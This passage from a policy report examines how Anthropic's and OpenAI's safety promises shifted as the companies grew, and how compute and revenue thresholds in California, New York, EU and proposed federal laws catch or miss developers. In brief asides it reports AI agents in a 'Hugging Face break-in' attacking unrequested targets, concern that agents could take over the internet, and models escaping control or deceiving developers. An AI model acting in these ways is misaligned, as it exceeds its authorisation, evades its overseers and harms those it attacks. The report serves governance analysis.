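| October 2024 | $1bn | $18bn | 900 | Keeps the promise but adds a competitor clause |
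| February 2026 | $14bn | $380bn | – | Drops the general promise to pause; adds regular risk reports and outside review |
| Late 2026 | $67bn | $2.2tn | 5,300 | Delays some releases and training; gives outside evaluators access like that of employees |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| December 2023 | $2bn | $86bn | 770 | First framework, with limits on releasing and developing risky models |
| April 2025 | $10bn | $300bn | 3,000 | Adds a competitor clause |
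| October 2025 | $20bn | $500bn | – | Restructures; a safety committee keeps the power to halt releases |
| Late 2026 | $50bn | $1.25tn | – | Pauses parts of its frontier development; supports an industry slowdown |

### Restraint before they had much to lose

Both companies held back a product when they were small. In February 2019, OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote text, because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages, finishing that November. Anthropic had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but kept it private to do more safety work and avoid starting an AI race. It released Claude in March 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had started such a race.

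Neither company had an established business to protect at the time, so franchise value can't explain this restraint. The founders' beliefs are a more likely explanation. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues looked for such clauses in the safety frameworks of 13 organisations. They found explicit or implied versions at six: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They found none at Magic or Cohere, the two small start-ups on their list.

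Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, the policy allowed an exception if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk. If Anthropic used this exception, it had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

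OpenAI added such a clause only in April 2025, with stricter conditions. To relax its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Meta's definition of a critical model has a similar effect. A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without it, so two equally dangerous models from different companies might both avoid the label.

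The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards achieve little if a terrorist can get the same help from another model. The careful company still pays for the safeguards and may lose customers because of them.

Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely know this. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it knows much less about rivals' models. Criminals may not know which model has the weakest safeguards, or may do more harm with two weakly guarded models than with one. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

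The clauses are also more dangerous at large companies, because accidents increase with the number of users. Suppose dropping a safeguard seriously harms one user in a million. If a developer with 10 million users drops it, 10 people come to serious harm. If a developer with a billion users follows its example, so do another 1,000.

Competitor clauses can also let the least careful company set the standard for the others. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival still lets it relax its safeguards as the rival relaxes its own. Each change may look harmless, but ten changes that each raise the total risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%.

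### Anthropic's pause promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, including keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them alone.

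Version 3.0 still sometimes requires delays, but only for models that could dramatically speed up important research. The table compares Anthropic's duties when such a model lacks adequate safeguards.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Must stop | Must delay while it has a significant lead |
| Rivals are close and demonstrably careful | Must stop | Must delay until it is at least as careful |
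| A close rival is demonstrably careless | May lower its required safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Rivals are close, but their safeguards are unclear | Must stop | No duty to delay |

The last row matters most because companies rarely have good evidence about their rivals' safeguards. Anthropic previously had to stop unless it had evidence that a rival was careless, but now it has to stop only if it has evidence that it has a clear lead or that its rivals are careful. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also said it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but this creates no firm duty (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

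Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, so they didn't persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone, since RAND had found that protecting models from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

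Competition was another reason Anthropic eased its restrictions. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

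Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change on the forum LessWrong, acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

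The critics have a good point, because a promise to pause means little if the company can withdraw it before keeping it would hurt its business. The new policy at least gives outsiders a more accurate idea of what Anthropic will do.

### Shorter tests and a smaller safety team at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2023 framework barred it from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk remained above "high". The April 2025 version still requires safeguards for dangerous capabilities, but lets OpenAI adjust them if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for dropping a requirement to test specially trained versions of its models.

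OpenAI was also spending less time on tests before release. Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers sometimes had only days, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which is plausible for routine tests but less so for dangers that nobody has thought to look for.

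In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, left for Anthropic, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI's total staff grew from 770 in November 2023 to about 1,700 in September 2024. If Kokotajlo's figures are right, this group's share of the staff fell from about 4% to 1%.

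### What growth paid for

Anthropic now does safety work that a company of 160 people would have struggled to do. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. In October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding ways past its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal was to at least match the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding such weaknesses.

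Outside review has also become more thorough. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on extensive private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

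OpenAI has also become more open in some ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, and METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents.

However, growth has made Anthropic less open with its own staff. In July 2026, it stopped sharing completely unredacted risk reports with all regular staff and required only that at least 200 employees see them. It said it needed to protect sensitive information as it grew. Two hundred is less than 4% of its 5,300 employees, though the others still receive a lightly redacted version.

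### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to develop their models' capabilities more slowly. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman and Musk*.

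In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the call: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in the Hugging Face break-in a group of AI agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

The plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wasn't proposing to stop training models.

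OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In an open letter, more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back international work on tools that would make a slowdown possible. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warned government intervention could mainly protect incumbents' profits. The executives' support fits that suspicion, because each could slow down under a common rule without losing ground to the others, but they could also have been sincere.

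Anthropic's actions are better evidence of its intentions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better ways to detect misuse, and limited employees' use of one model. It had also brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

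Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving future ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal limit on this kind of self-improvement, and Parekh puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the voluntary 14-day wait inadequate. In its hypothetical scenario, AI reaches a critical level after six more generations of Claude. Anthropic's voluntary waits would then add 84 days in total, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

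In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Who can order a delay

Selling shares to the public could make a company less cautious if the new owners push for faster growth. Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no power to force this, according to Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company shares, elects most of the board. A company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders holds one share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

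Public shareholders therefore can neither force Anthropic to hurry nor stop its founders if they act recklessly. The founders keep control until the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

The trust has some power over safety decisions. If Anthropic wants to proceed with a risky model mainly because rivals' models are also risky, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Since April 2026 the trust can also request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. But the board can change the safety policy without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first.

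Going public led Anthropic to disclose more about risk. In a November 10 filing for the share sale, it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a safety document from the previous day had said Anthropic's newest model probably hadn't met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing is about Anthropic's overall progress and the safety document is about a single model.

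Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement of the November delays, according to Parekh. One morning of trading is weak evidence, especially for such a volatile stock, but the rise suggests that a short delay needn't frighten shareholders.

OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal control can fail when employees have a lot of money at stake. In November 2023 the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

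In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. OpenAI's non-profit kept the right to appoint the board and about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The non-profit's safety committee can halt a release.

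### Growth, investors, rivals or stronger models?

Growth alone does not explain the weaker promises well, because Google and Meta were already huge when they weakened theirs. A Future of Life Institute panel described the changes at all four companies as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Growth better explains the extra reports and tests, since they cost money.

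Pressure from investors is possible but hard to show. OpenAI added its competitor clause about two weeks after it announced a funding round at a $300 billion valuation, and Anthropic dropped its general pause promise 12 days after announcing one at $380 billion. But both companies raise money so often that many policy changes would fall close to a funding round by chance.

Stronger models made the old promises more expensive to keep. Suppose that in 2023 Anthropic saw a 5% chance that its promise would force it to give up half a year's revenue, and that by early 2026 the chance had risen to 50%.

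| | Yearly revenue | Half a year's revenue | Chance of a pause | Expected cost | Share of yearly revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | $100 million | $50 million | 5% | $2.5 million | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | $14 billion | $7 billion | 50% | $3.5 billion | 25% |

The expected cost of keeping the promise to pause rises 1,400-fold in dollars, mostly because Anthropic grew. As a share of revenue it rises only tenfold, entirely because a pause becomes more likely. This would explain why Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and weakened its promise in the same period, since more dangerous models raise both the risk of leaving safeguards unchanged and the expected cost of keeping the promise.

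Competition also fits the timing. Anthropic blamed competition when it changed the policy in February 2026, and by the November delays its models ranked first and OpenAI's latest had disappointed. A company that is ahead can wait more easily than one that is behind, as several of the race models predict. The delays would be stronger evidence of caution if Anthropic had made them while a rival was ahead.

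## Which developers do compute and revenue thresholds catch and miss?

Anthropic and OpenAI could weaken their safety promises because they had written those promises themselves. Companies can't rewrite laws that way, though some laws may not apply to them. Most frontier AI laws apply only above a compute threshold, and several add a revenue threshold, so size here means training compute and yearly revenue. Current legal thresholds reliably catch the biggest developers, but are much worse at catching well-funded labs that sell nothing and efficient makers of open-weight models.

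### California's two lines

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material change the developer makes. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model.

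A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

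| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developers below the revenue line | Large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a basic report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without punishment | Yes | Yes |
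| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk tests | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous channel for staff concerns | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation | No | Yes |

The duties in the middle column are light. The basic report covers details like the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and need not mention danger. A company below the revenue line must report a critical incident, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The break-ins during tests in 2026 would probably not have counted unless a model had also deceived its developer.

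The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits planned from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million and excluded models below the compute threshold altogether. They removed the attorney general's proposed power to change the definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can make them.

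In the law's findings, the legislature states its aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" but warns that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it puts the law into practice.

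### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act was originally broader. It covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, and set a floor of $100 million in computing costs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. New York still requires incident reports sooner than California does, within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a frontier model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three state laws as enacted.

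The European Union's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

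The United States has no federal law of this kind. A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee. Its lowest tier starts at 10^26 operations. The higher tiers depend on how much a company and its affiliates spent on developing AI over the past 36 months, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

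Under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a "large" developer would need at least $1 billion in qualifying spending and more than $50 million in revenue, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. The act counts spending on security and evaluation as well as training, so a company can't stay under the threshold by relabelling research as safety work. Large developers would face independent audits every year. For a higher tier of "very large" developers, licensed outside organisations would judge whether each developer's safety framework is adequate, according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation.

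The bill's forerunner, a June discussion draft, set its tiers by revenue alone, with thresholds of $50 million and $500 million a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, so the spending figures here, which come from the July text, may not be final.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Compute line | Money line |
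| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the fuller duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted | 10^26 | Modelled on California |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed | 10^26 | For "large" developers, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
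| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Proposed | 10^25 | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |

The last row comes from Anthropic's suggestions for a law, published in June (Anthropic, 2026). The word "or" in the proposed financial threshold greatly affects which developers the law would cover.

### Six developers against the lines

A line misses a developer wrongly if the developer can build a model capable of catastrophic harm but escapes the fuller duties. It catches one wrongly if the developer's models add little danger. Judging this takes an estimate of training compute, which few companies publish. A common rule of thumb is

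operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers a model learns, active ones are those it uses at each step, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Z.ai's GLM-5, released in February 2026, has about 40 billion active parameters and learned from about 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. GLM-5.3, the later model that came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws, would have needed nearly 15 times as much to pass California's line.

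Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a well-funded lab without revenue. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion.

| Developer | SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's June framework | Verdict |
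| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, a large incumbent | Fuller duties | Covered | Higher tiers | Covered | Rightly caught |
| Anthropic, a grown entrant | Fuller duties | Covered | Higher tiers | Covered | Rightly caught |
| xAI, owned by SpaceX | Fuller duties, counting SpaceX's revenue | Covered | Higher tiers | Covered | Rightly caught |
| Safe Superintelligence, rich but without revenue | Lighter duties if it trains above 10^26 | Not until it puts a model on the EU market | Lowest tier at most | Covered above 10^25 if it spends over $1 billion a year | Wrongly missed by laws in force |
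| Z.ai, an efficient maker of open-weight models | Probably none | Close to the line; the Commission could designate it | Probably none | Probably none | Wrongly missed |
| Mistral, behind the frontier | Probably none | Covered unless it rebuts the presumption | Probably none | Depends on its revenue and spending | Possibly caught wrongly in the EU |

The affiliate rule works as intended for xAI. Without it, a company could avoid the fuller duties by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary with no sales. The rule probably covered xAI even before the merger, because Elon Musk controlled both companies. It doesn't cover ordinary investors, so Amazon's stake in Anthropic doesn't make the two affiliates.

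Safe Superintelligence is the most worrying gap in California's law. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 400 trillion operations a second in training, about two-fifths of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If the lab had no other costs, $3 billion would pay for about twenty such runs. Yet it would have no duty to write a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of using its model internally. Even the basic report is due only when a company releases a model to others. The dangers a lab like this could cause are those of an unreleased model, such as its escape from the developer's control.

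The FRONTIER Act's tiers are based on spending, but the "large" tier also requires $50 million in revenue, so a lab with no sales would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. Anthropic's framework handles this case better because high spending alone is enough, though its threshold of $1 billion a year is high for a lab that had raised $3 billion in total.

Missing Z.ai is the more urgent problem because its models are already public. The fuller duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers above both thresholds, and Z.ai's revenue is far below $500 million and its compute appears to be far below 10^26. The law also covers companies based outside the state, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a developer in Beijing. Z.ai is closest to Europe's threshold of 10^25, which GLM-5.3 passed if it took 50% more compute than GLM-5.

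Mistral is the developer the thresholds most likely catch by mistake. Epoch AI estimated that training Mistral Large 2, a 2024 model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold. Leading models now take about 10^27, or 50 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Mistral could argue that a new model the size of Mistral Large 2 would be less capable than the leaders, and ask for release from the duties. But Mistral also came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades, so some oversight of it may be useful.

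### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute became the usual measure because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Dangerous capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. Outsiders can also estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the law's definitions, whether a company can tell in advance that it will be covered, how simple that is to determine, and whether others can check it.

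*Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article on compute as a regulatory measure, lists other ways to sort models, including benchmark scores, user numbers and revenue. A company training its first model will find each of these harder to predict than compute.

The 10^26 threshold has a weaker basis than the use of compute as a measure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced it when no model on the market had reached that level, which made it a reasonable way to get early notice of the next generation. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to cross it, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for the threshold, and nobody has shown that danger begins there, but three state laws now use it as a permanent boundary.

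### How a model under the line can be dangerous

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate has continued, the compute needed after t months is

C × (1/2)^(t/8)

where C is the original amount. A model that needed 10^26 operations in February 2025 would need only about 1.5 × 10^25 in December 2026. The researchers' range was wide, from 5 to 14 months per halving, which puts the figure anywhere between about 5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. All of these are below California's line.

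Distillation is a faster way to get under the compute threshold. A developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If each exchange was 2,000 tokens long, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on all of them would take about 8 × 10^21 operations by the rule of thumb, roughly a thousandth of what GLM-5's main training took. The distilled model gains skills that cost the stronger model's developer far more to produce, while its own training compute hardly changes. New York's original text covered distilled models, but the amended law doesn't.

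The third weakness is that SB 53 doesn't count the computation a model uses while answering, though it does count reinforcement learning, a large part of how developers now improve reasoning models. A user can get better results by running a model for longer or repeatedly. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of Anthropic's trials. If each attempt on a target independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Some targets will resist every attempt, so the real gain is smaller. Repeated attempts help most with tasks like hacking, where the attacker can see immediately which one worked.

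Compute thresholds can also miss developers who modify open-weight models. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and removes its safeguards with a small amount of extra training. The altered model is above the compute threshold, but SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself used or intends to use. The start-up therefore seems to have no duties under the law, even though it made the model more dangerous.

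### How many models will pass 10^26

The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which implies the number will nearly double each year.

The first figure already looks low. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released at least 15 models in 2026. These companies rarely publish training compute, but if leading models take about 10^27 operations, most of the 15 are probably above 10^26. With models from 2025 and those from Meta and other companies, the total has probably already reached 30. If the count started at 30 at the beginning of 2027, it would reach 240 by 2030 if it doubled every year and about 800 if it tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic have been at least tripling their spending on compute each year, though companies use much of the increase to train bigger models rather than more of them.

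The number of companies will grow more slowly than the number of models, since one developer can release a dozen models. A count of 200 models could mean only 20 or 30 developers. SB 53's heaviest duties fall on companies, each of which writes one framework for all its frontier models.

Whether the extra coverage is a mistake depends on whether a model's danger is absolute or relative to the other models available. The Center for Data Innovation treats it as a mistake because lawmakers meant to single out a handful of exceptional systems. That is right if danger is relative, since defenders with much better models may be able to find and fix every flaw that an older model could exploit. If danger is absolute, a model that can guide someone through making a virus stays just as dangerous when a better model exists. The threshold should then cover 200 models if 200 can do this, and it should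 probably fall as algorithms improve. The relative view is more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because vaccinating people takes time even with a better model.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time, whether risk depends on a model's position relative to the frontier or on its absolute capability. In the first case, the threshold catches a growing number of models that have fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. In the second, it misses a growing number of risky models because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. European law handles this somewhat better than California's, because the European Commission can change the threshold to reflect more efficient algorithms and hardware, while California's yearly review only produces a recommendation.

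### What revenue measures

A revenue threshold measures whether a company can afford to comply. Writing a framework, running tests and answering regulators costs roughly the same for a company with $50 million in sales as for one with $50 billion. Exempting the smaller company is a sensible way to avoid overburdening it, although Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

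A developer's revenue is a very poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A model's ability to help with an attack doesn't depend on how many subscriptions its developer sells. Revenue is a somewhat better guide to everyday harms, because a company with high sales usually has many users. But SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and one user may be enough to cause that.

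Revenue thresholds also tend to exempt the companies that liability deters least, which are those that couldn't pay for a disaster. Low revenue doesn't always mean a company has little to lose, though, since Safe Superintelligence has no sales but had a $32 billion valuation.

Revenue thresholds also catch fast-growing developers late. Suppose a company's annualized revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from $100 million in January to $1 billion in December. Its revenue for the calendar year is only about $390 million, so SB 53 treats it as small throughout the following year, even if its annualized revenue grows tenfold again, to $10 billion. Anthropic grew almost that fast between late 2023 and late 2024. Spending is a better early signal, because a developer has to pay for its chips before it has a model to sell.

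California's SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, while Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. The difference would matter to a bank or retailer that trained a large model for its own use. Under SB 53, that company would have the same duties as OpenAI, which is reasonable if the threshold is meant to identify companies that can afford to comply.

In 2025 Anthropic suggested a lower revenue threshold of about $100 million a year, or alternatively about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, started from the same revenue figure but never included the spending alternative. Because it has no spending test, the law gives a lab like Safe Superintelligence only its lighter duties.

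### The dispute over 10^25

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill. Anthropic had written the bill and was pitching it to lawmakers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, attacked the draft's compute threshold of 10^25 operations. He said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

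EconoTimes reports that Sacks took up the subject again on November 30, arguing that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what leading models use and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. He has a point about the compute threshold taken alone. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford.

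Anthropic's framework combines the compute threshold with a financial test. It applies only to companies that also have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the final bill keeps the financial test, it would not cover a start-up with $20 million in sales unless the company spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* concluded in June that the combined test would cover only a small number of companies.

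Sacks's point about what happens "eventually" still needs an answer. A company that sells coding tools can pass $500 million in AI revenue while far from the frontier, and it would meet both tests if it then trained a modest model of its own. The number of such companies will grow as AI revenue grows.

The case for the lower threshold is that dangerous models are taking less compute to train. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that the necessary compute may fall and suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on capabilities. GLM-5 supports the concern, since it was trained with an estimated 7 × 10^24 operations and its successor, GLM-5.3, is good at exploiting software flaws. But lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would help only temporarily. If the compute needed halves every eight months, a tenfold cut makes up for about 27 months of progress.

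Safety advocates made the opposite criticism, that the draft did too little to regulate the companies it covered. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and only for certain kinds of disaster. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

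A federal override of state law could also leave some developers uncovered. Suppose a developer trains above 10^26 operations, has little revenue and spends $400 million a year. California now requires it to report serious incidents and protects its whistleblowers. A federal law with Anthropic's money test would not cover this developer, and if the law also cancelled California's reporting rules, the developer would not have to report incidents to anyone. Cimino said the draft would leave whistleblower laws to the states.

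Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. Sacks invests in start-ups professionally, and Anthropic can afford compliance costs that some of its rivals can't. They disagree about the compute threshold, but the revenue or spending threshold matters more for the developers most likely to be exempt. Z.ai could train a model with well over 10^25 operations and remain exempt under Anthropic's framework until it earned or spent far more than it does now.

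## How do size exemptions change what companies do, and what could replace them?

A size exemption spares small developers a fixed cost that would take a larger share of revenue from them than from large companies. But it may exempt the companies with the weakest reasons to be careful. In this section, size mostly means revenue, though the French law discussed below defines it by number of workers.

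### What compliance costs

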